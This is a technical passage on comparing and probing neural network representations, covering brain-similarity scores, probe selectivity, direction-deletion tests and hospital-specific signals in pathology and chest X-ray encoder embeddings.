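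If the preferred directions coincide with the stimuli, each stimulus activates one neuron, and the dot product between neighbouring stimuli is 0. Rotating all four preferred directions by 45 degrees makes each stimulus activate two neurons, one of which also responds to the next stimulus, and the dot product becomes 0.5. A linear readout adjusted to each arrangement recovers the stimulus direction exactly, but CKA between the two arrangements is only 0.82 on these stimuli.

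This result applies when the task treats all directions alike. If an image's orientation matters, as it does for X-rays, rotating the preferred directions may affect performance. The problem also disappears in networks where rotating the stimulus only rotates the embedding.

Whether a low RSA score matters for a self-supervised encoder depends on how the encoder is used. In the examples above, a later output stays fixed while the layer underneath varies. An image search has no later layer to compensate for that variation, because it ranks images directly by the distances between their embeddings. If P, Q and R were photographs in the search collection, the extra unit would change which of them the user sees first. A low RSA score is therefore direct evidence of different behaviour in image search, but it may have no practical consequence when a trained classifier sits on top of the embedding.

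### When a hard task forces agreement

Independently trained networks often resemble each other, possibly for good reasons. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) develops the idea that a harder task has fewer possible solutions, so any two of them are more likely to be alike. The paper proves two main results.

One concerns networks that already match up to a linear map (with a constant shift allowed) in two neighbouring layers. Between those layers, each unit applies a nonlinear function, such as cutting off negative values. If the task depends on that step, only a matching of individual units, up to order and scale, can preserve the linear match on both sides. The guaranteed share of matching units is

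$$\frac{m}{d},$$

where $d$ is the width of the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of its units with which the network could still solve the task. In a layer of 3,072 units, a task that requires at least 1,536 would force half of them to match. A task that requires only 300 would guarantee about 10%.

The other result starts with a linear match between networks at only a late layer and extends it backwards, one layer at a time, to the earlier layers.

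This second result requires each layer to be minimal, which rules out redundant units such as exact copies. It also requires the weights to avoid certain exceptional combinations. Such combinations are infinitely rare among all possible weights, but nobody has proved that training avoids them.

The theorems are compatible with the elephant-shaped representations, since minimality excludes the extra and duplicated units that provide much of the freedom to shape representations this way. The theorems don't guarantee a high RSA or CKA score. Yamins and Nayebi note that two networks can have the same set of units but different numbers of copies of each, which can make their distance tables arbitrarily different. They propose removing this task-irrelevant part before comparing the tables.

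Nobody has shown that large self-supervised encoders meet these conditions. Yamins and Nayebi argue that $m/d$ is probably not tiny in networks trained on demanding tasks, partly because larger models keep improving, which suggests they use the extra units. They acknowledge that measuring it would require experiments such as pruning units or retraining with narrower layers. DINOv3's developers could remove its few very large dimensions with little loss, which is a reason for caution but doesn't settle how many nonlinear units each layer needs.

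There are further obstacles to applying the theory to encoders:

- Two encoders with different training objectives or data do not solve the same task. The theorems compare solutions to one task.
- In a transformer, the embedding usually comes from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The match between individual units doesn't extend to its coordinates, although a linear match can.
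- Real networks match only approximately. The theory has a version for this case, but the permitted error can grow at each layer. If it doubled at every one of ten layers, the squared error in the bound would grow about a million times. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these growth factors for standard architectures.

The available evidence is encouraging but limited. Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment with image classifiers trained from different random starting points. The match between the classifiers' activity was close to linear before each nonlinear step, less so after it, and close to linear again before the next.

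Qian and Pehlevan trained recurrent networks on small memory and decision tasks and also found that ordinary training led to nearly the same solution every time. But when they penalised similarity to a previously trained network, they got quite different solutions, some of which did better under heavy noise. Convergence in ordinary training therefore doesn't prove that a task has only one good solution. Yamins and Nayebi could reply that they expect such simple tasks to have several.

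### What a brain-similarity score supports

The same questions arise when researchers rank networks by their similarity to the brain. A common method uses linear regression to predict each recorded neuron's response to an image from the activations of a network's units. The regression is fitted on some images and tested on others. The Brain-Score benchmark combines these neural predictions with predictions of behaviour.

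A high score means that linear combinations of the network's units can predict much of how those neurons' responses vary across those images. It doesn't mean that the brain contains what the network contains. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that predictivity is asymmetric. In the example with ten shared dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the network with the random activity predicts the other one perfectly, but the other network predicts only about 1% of the variance in the random one.

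A high score for predicting brain activity also does not identify the features responsible. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) examined which visual features drive predictions of activity in macaque IT cortex and concluded that good predictions are not a good measure of alignment.

Fitting can also conceal differences between networks. Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*, found that trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. Fitting the networks to the brain data, which adjusts how much each feature counts, improved the match by a further 124%, so a large part of the final score depends on this adjustment. They infer that the relative prevalence of features in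 human inferior temporal cortex does not readily emerge from training.

The choice of measure changes the ranking too. Soni and colleagues (2024) scored a collection of models against brain data with regression, RSA and CKA. According to Yamins and Nayebi, the correlations between the scores were 0.73 for regression and RSA, 0.67 for regression and CKA, and 0.64 for RSA and CKA. If the scores are normally distributed, two measures put about 28% of model pairs in opposite orders when their correlation is 0.64, and about 24% when it is 0.73. These measures can separate very good models from very poor ones, but a narrow lead under one of them is weak evidence that a model matches the brain better.

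Researchers can judge similarity measures by how well they track differences in behaviour, but the result may depend on which models they compare. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* that RSA and CKA tracked these differences better than regression did. Yamins and Nayebi respond that many of the networks in the study had random filters and performed poorly. They predict that regression would do better among networks that perform well, but have not tested this.

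Despite these weaknesses, brain scores do constrain models. Across vision, hearing and language, networks that perform their task better tend to predict brain activity better. Their layers also usually match brain areas in order, from early to late. Yamins and Nayebi argue that high dimensionality alone would not produce this ordering. Untrained networks also predict brain activity well above chance, so the improvement with training and the order of the layers are better evidence than a high score alone.

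In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) call for a stricter standard that requires a model to match both behaviour and internal activity. A model would pass if it differed from a brain no more than individual brains differ from each other. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) warn that this threshold could be too lenient. If two people compute a hard feature in different ways, one person's brain activity will poorly predict the other's for that feature, and a model that lacks the feature could still meet the threshold.

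Low scores are often easier to interpret. If there is enough reliable data to fit a linear combination of a network's units to a group of neurons, and none predicts their responses, then the network either lacks something those neurons encode or represents it only nonlinearly. A low score can therefore rule out a network as a model of IT cortex. A hospital can learn much less about an encoder from this comparison, because a network can match IT cortex on ordinary photographs and still group chest X-rays by the scanner that took them.

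## Probing for information a representation contains

An auditor can test whether an encoder's embeddings reveal which scanner took an X-ray by training a probe to predict the scanner from the embeddings alone. A probe tests one property that the auditor has already named and has labels for, whereas pair explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. But a probe can find a feature that hardly affects the distances between embeddings and so hardly affects RSA or CKA.

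### Setting up a probe

To test whether chest X-ray embeddings reveal the hospital, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the encoder and embed every image.
2. Divide the images into training and test sets by patient. Two X-rays of one patient can be nearly identical, and a probe that recognises the patient also knows the hospital.
3. Train a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, on the training embeddings. It computes a score $w_h^\top f(x) + b_h$ for each hospital $h$ and predicts the hospital with the highest score.
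4. Measure its accuracy on the test set and compare it with baselines.

The simplest baseline is to guess the largest class every time. For *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues collected 5,036 slides of stomach tissue from five hospitals, one of which supplied 52% of them. A probe that always predicted that hospital would be right 52% of the time, but its balanced accuracy, which counts all five hospitals equally, would be 20%.

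The auditor should also train the same probe on raw pixels or simple measurements such as average brightness, and on embeddings from an untrained encoder with the same architecture. If the probe does as well on these inputs as on the trained encoder's embeddings, training the encoder did not make the property easier to read. A later classifier could still use the property, so its presence in the embeddings may matter for the audit.

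*What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases*, a 2026 benchmark of 284 breast cancer patients, compared predictions of immune gene activity from a 1,536-number embedding with predictions from 54 simple cell counts. The embedding's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.561 with the measured values, and the cell counts' predictions reached 0.518, so the embedding added little. Comparing the embedding only with shuffled labels would not have shown how small the gain was.

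*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which probes are used to detect whether a text was in a language model's training data. In several popular test sets, the texts from the training data are older than the others. A classifier with no access to the model can separate the two groups by topic and style, so a probe's success on these test sets doesn't show that the model retains any information about the texts it was trained on.

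### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorising. Suppose it has to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's embeddings. If the embedding identifies the word, the probe can learn that "table" is usually a noun, even if the encoder doesn't represent parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this effect. A control task gives each distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising words and remembering what goes with them. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, draw the random labels from the same distribution as the real ones, which makes the two tasks comparable. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. Here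 are two made-up probes for a property with two equally common labels:

| | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger probe | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Smaller probe | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The larger probe gives weaker evidence despite its higher accuracy. It can memorise the labels of most words, which could account for nearly all its success. The smaller probe does no better than chance on random labels, so its 80% accuracy must come from something that words with the same real label have in common. The representation may still contain the property, but the larger probe is a poor way to test for it.

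In a control task for images, an auditor could give every tissue slide a random label that all its patches share. But if the test slides are new, memorising the training slides doesn't help, so any probe scores at chance. Splitting the data by source has already ruled out this kind of memorising. Control tasks are more useful when the same words, patients or slides have to appear in both the training and test sets.

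### Why a stronger probe is not a better test

Voita and Titov, and separately Pimentel and colleagues, raised an objection that applies even when a probe memorises nothing. As Braun summarises it, a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property that is computable from the input. The encoder computes the embedding from the input, so the embedding cannot hold more information about a property $y$ than the input does:

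$$I(f(x);y) \le I(x;y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If no two inputs share an embedding, the two sides are equal, even if the encoder is untrained. With enough labels, a powerful probe could then do as well on the embeddings as on the pixels, and its accuracy would reveal little about the encoder.

The usual view is that a probe should measure how easily a simple model can extract information from a representation. Suppose a property depends on whether two coordinates of an encoder's output have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, while a small nonlinear probe can get all of them. If another encoder stores the product of the two coordinates, a linear probe can predict the property perfectly, even though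 both encoders hold the same information about it.

An encoder also makes a property more accessible if a linear probe needs fewer labels to predict it, for example 100 labelled images rather than 10,000 to reach 90% accuracy. Reporting accuracy at several training sizes, for the same family of probes, shows this difference even when probes on two encoders eventually reach the same accuracy.

### Present, readable and used

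An embedding contains information if some function can recover it, and the information is linearly readable if a linear probe can recover it. A later system uses the information if changing it would change that system's output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount that researchers compiled a rich catalogue of information in model activations between 2016 and 2019, and urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

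A successful linear probe shows that a representation contains the information in a form a linear model can read. It cannot show that the original model uses that information, because the probe is a separate model with its own weights. Similarly, *Cosine Misleads* found that the vision-language models it studied largely ignored latents that closely matched their targets.

A model's training loss can become less sensitive to a property that a probe can still read. Wang and colleagues followed two language models through 19 stages of training and measured how much of the loss gradient lay along the directions that a probe used, compared with random directions and a control task. For several properties, probe selectivity rose to a plateau, while the gradient's share along the probe's directions peaked early and then fell. A model can rely on a property and still tolerate small changes to it,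 so a small gradient doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the property. Testing whether the model uses it requires making a larger change to the property.

### Removing what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed such a test, amnesic probing, in 2021. It removes a property from a model's activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Many researchers use a simpler version that deletes only the single direction $w$ found by the probe. If $w$ has length 1 and $h$ is the activation vector, this gives

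$$h' = h - (h^\top w)\,w .$$

Some researchers try to delete a property from a representation, then take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the property usually remains in the representation afterwards.

Deleting the direction a probe reads may not remove the property it predicts. Suppose a two-number embedding stores a property $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. Whether a later system fails depends on which coordinate it reads. The example depends on the probe ignoring one copy, since a probe that weighted both equally would point along $(1,1)$, and deleting that direction would remove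 both.

In real networks, the property did survive. Jiang trained small sequence models on tasks such as parity, which involves determining whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd number of ones so far. When Jiang deleted one direction from a model called Mamba, a refitted probe scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the deletion. In 58 of 60 trained models, the refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Refitting the probe is therefore a quick check to run before interpreting any deletion.

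The fuller test repeats the deletion. It fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another to what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance or the budget runs out. It then runs the model without all of those directions. Removing many directions can damage a model whatever they encode, so Jiang also removed the same number of random directions. The loss is the share of above-chance accuracy that disappears:

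$$\frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}} .$$

For Mamba-2 on parity, the procedure removed an average of 66 of 128 directions, after which a newly trained probe scored 0.517, close to the chance level of 0.5. The model lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy, while removing random directions caused no loss. On parity and a permutation-composition task, the loss from deleting one direction was at most 4.9%, so that simpler test would have wrongly suggested that the models didn't need the information.

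Comparing the result with the removal of random directions matters more when the test removes most of the layer. In a task that tracks how deeply brackets nest, removing 100 chosen directions lowered one transformer's performance by 93%, but removing 100 random ones lowered it by 59%. With 32 directions, the drops were 83% and 4%, which is much clearer evidence that the choice of directions matters.

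One Mamba model gave the opposite result. After the test removed 23 directions, a linear probe scored 0.514, yet the model still solved the parity task. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form. In larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 tests reached chance before the budget ran out, so those results underestimate the effect of complete removal.

An auditor can apply the same test to a disease classifier by removing the directions that reveal the hospital and checking whether the diagnoses change. The auditor shouldn't retrain the classifier before checking, because a retrained one might use other information. But if one hospital has sicker patients, the directions that separate hospitals will overlap with those that track disease, so removing them can worsen the diagnoses even if the classifier never relied on the hospital's identity.

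### Changing behaviour without a readable answer

A model can also produce an answer that a readout did not find in its activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering with the logit lens. Steering adds a vector to a language model's activations to make it perform a task, such as naming a word's opposite. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to see whether the answer is already there.

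Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the logit lens failed, but in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the lens could not find the answer at any layer. The reverse happened in only three. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, and no decoder recovered it in the other five. On a task about the colours of objects, probes scored above 0.82 by using how common each answer was, and the control task ruled out six such false positives.

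Nadaf measured readability before steering, and the vector may cause later layers to compute an answer that wasn't there before, so these results don't mean that models use information they lack. Repeating the readout after steering showed large changes in the Mistral models but almost none on these tasks in Llama and Gemma. A failed readout at one stage therefore gives an auditor weak evidence about what the model can do later.

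### Hospital signatures in pathology embeddings

Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves identifiable traces in the images. *HERO* (2026) argues that if an encoder's embeddings contain information about the hospital, scanner or stain, any downstream model inherits it. The downstream model does have access to that information, but whether it uses it depends on its own training.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, trained linear probes on embeddings from ten pathology encoders. The probes identified which of five hospitals a patch came from with 93% to 99% accuracy, and which of five cancers it showed with 69% to 83% accuracy. Identifying the cancer is a slightly harder task, since every patch carries the hospital's stain but some contain too little tissue to identify the cancer.

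Leakage could also have raised both scores. The dataset had ten patches from each slide, and de Jong and colleagues don't say whether they kept each slide's patches together when they split the data into five parts. If they split the patches at random, the training set would have included about seven other patches from the same slide as each test patch, and a probe could have identified the hospital by recognising the slide.

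Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, avoided this problem in a study of 20 pathology encoders using 20,400 small images, or tiles, from the Camelyon collection. Their probes classified each tile by a vote among its 11 nearest neighbours, excluding tiles from the same slide. Balanced accuracy was 0.93 to 0.99 for telling tumour from normal tissue and 0.91 to 1.00 for identifying the hospital.

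Both properties were readable in every encoder, so Grisi and colleagues also measured which had more influence on the distances. For each tile, let $d_{\text{hospital}}$ be the average cosine distance to the five nearest tiles from the same hospital with the other diagnosis, and $d_{\text{disease}}$ the average distance to the five nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from other hospitals. The margin is

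$$\frac{d_{\text{hospital}} - d_{\text{disease}}}{d_{\text{hospital}} + d_{\text{disease}}} .$$

If a tumour tile is at distance 0.2 from normal tiles at its own hospital and 0.3 from tumour tiles elsewhere, the margin is $-0.1/0.5=-0.2$, which means the hospital affects the tile's representation more than the disease does. The table gives selected results, with an encoder trained on ordinary photographs for comparison.

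| Encoder | Tumour probe | Hospital probe | Median margin | Tiles with margin of zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 23% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 47% |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | −0.03 | 65% |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2 (photographs) | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.05 | 35% |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well, but distances in Hibou-L depend mainly on the hospital. The hospital probe reaches 0.912 accuracy even on DINOv2, so training on pathology images isn't necessary for the hospital signature to appear. Across the 20 pathology encoders, the probe's accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the median margin. A nearest-neighbour probe depends on the same distances as the margin, which probably explains much of this correlation. A linear probe might not rank the encoders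 the same way.

To measure the effect on diagnosis, Grisi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on datasets in which the correlation between hospital and diagnosis ranged from zero to perfect. They divided the drop in performance by the above-chance performance without the correlation. For example, on a two-way task, where chance is 50%, a fall from 90% to 80% is a loss of 10 out of 40 points, or 25%.

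Encoders with higher margins lost less. On test images from the hospitals used in training, the rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. On images from new hospitals, it was 0.64 to 0.85. They also tested four encoders that represent whole slides, using prostate biopsies:

| Slide encoder | Change at hospitals used in training | Change at new hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| MOOZY | −6.5% | +4.8% |
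| PRISM | −7.8% | −8.3% |
| TITAN | −18.9% | −12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | −24.5% | −10.7% |

The hospital could be predicted almost perfectly from all four models' representations, yet the largest performance loss at familiar hospitals was nearly four times the smallest. Predictability alone was therefore a poor guide to how much performance a model would lose. Prov-GigaPath's smaller loss at new hospitals isn't reassuring, because its balanced accuracy there was only 0.548 before the correlation was introduced.

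This experiment shows how vulnerable an encoder is when hospital and diagnosis are correlated, as they were in the COVID-19 collection, where one source supplied only negative images. Because the experiment created the shortcut deliberately, it doesn't show that an existing classifier has learned it.

Vanchhay and colleagues removed part of the hospital signal by subtracting each hospital's average embedding. They then trained a classifier to detect stomach cancer and tested it on a hospital left out of training. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random cancer slide above a random normal one, rose only from 0.820 to 0.827, a difference that chance could explain.

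Such a small change doesn't show that the classifier didn't use hospital differences. Subtracting averages leaves any other differences between the hospitals in place. It may also remove some of the disease signal, because cancer made up 49% of the slides at one hospital and 31% at another.

Other studies find that differences in staining and scanning reduce accuracy. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of 14 types of soft tissue tumour, the accuracy of even the best models fell by 6% to 10% on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a few of those slides to the classifier's training data removed much of the gap. The encoder's output therefore still contained useful information about the tumours, and much of the drop came from how the classifier had learned to use it.

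AUC does not always reflect these problems. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study that scanned identical slides on different devices. The AUC stayed largely stable, but calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, shifted with the scanner. If a clinic acts on every predicted risk above 20%, such a shift can change who gets treated even if the ranking of patients stays the same. An auditor should therefore compare predicted probabilities as well as AUC.

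Reducing the hospital signature can leave an encoder just as useful. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports a method that raised the average robustness index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87, with no observed loss on downstream tasks. The index measures whether close neighbours tend to share a diagnosis but not a hospital, or a hospital but not a diagnosis. A higher value means the hospital has less influence on which samples are close together, but a linear probe may still be able to predict the hospital.

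### What a failed probe shows

A probe that performs at chance shows only that this kind of probe, trained on these labels, could not read the property from this layer. The information may be present in a nonlinear form or at another layer, or the labels may be too few or too noisy. A small test set can also hide a modest effect. If a probe gets 25 of 50 images right on a two-way task, its true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 63%.

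*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) shows that a probe's performance can depend heavily on which of an encoder's outputs it uses. The study added small artificial changes, such as blurred patches, to chest X-rays and tested whether probes could detect them. Across five encoders and three datasets, probes on the whole-image embedding often performed at or near chance. In every such case, probes on the same encoder's local patch embeddings reached an AUC of at least 0.99. The patch embeddings therefore contained information about the changes that a linear probe could not recover from the whole-image embedding.

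A failed linear probe does not justify the word "discard" in the title, since a nonlinear probe might have found the signal. The practical warning still applies to a hospital that plans to train a linear classifier on whole-image embeddings, because that classifier would have the same difficulty with similar small changes.

A failed linear probe is most informative when the later system is also linear and uses the same embedding. The system's score is then one of the linear functions the probe could have learned, so if none of those functions separates the hospitals, no threshold on the score will either. This conclusion requires enough data to trust the probe's failure, and it applies only to images like those in the test.

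The auditor can check that a probe could have succeeded by planting a known signal. For example, adding a faint marker to half the X-rays and probing for it shows whether the set-up can detect a cue of that size. If the probe finds the marker but not the hospital, the failure is more likely due to the embeddings than to a faulty test. The marker should be about as subtle as the signature the auditor is worried about, since finding a large black square is weak evidence that the probe could find a slight difference in grain.
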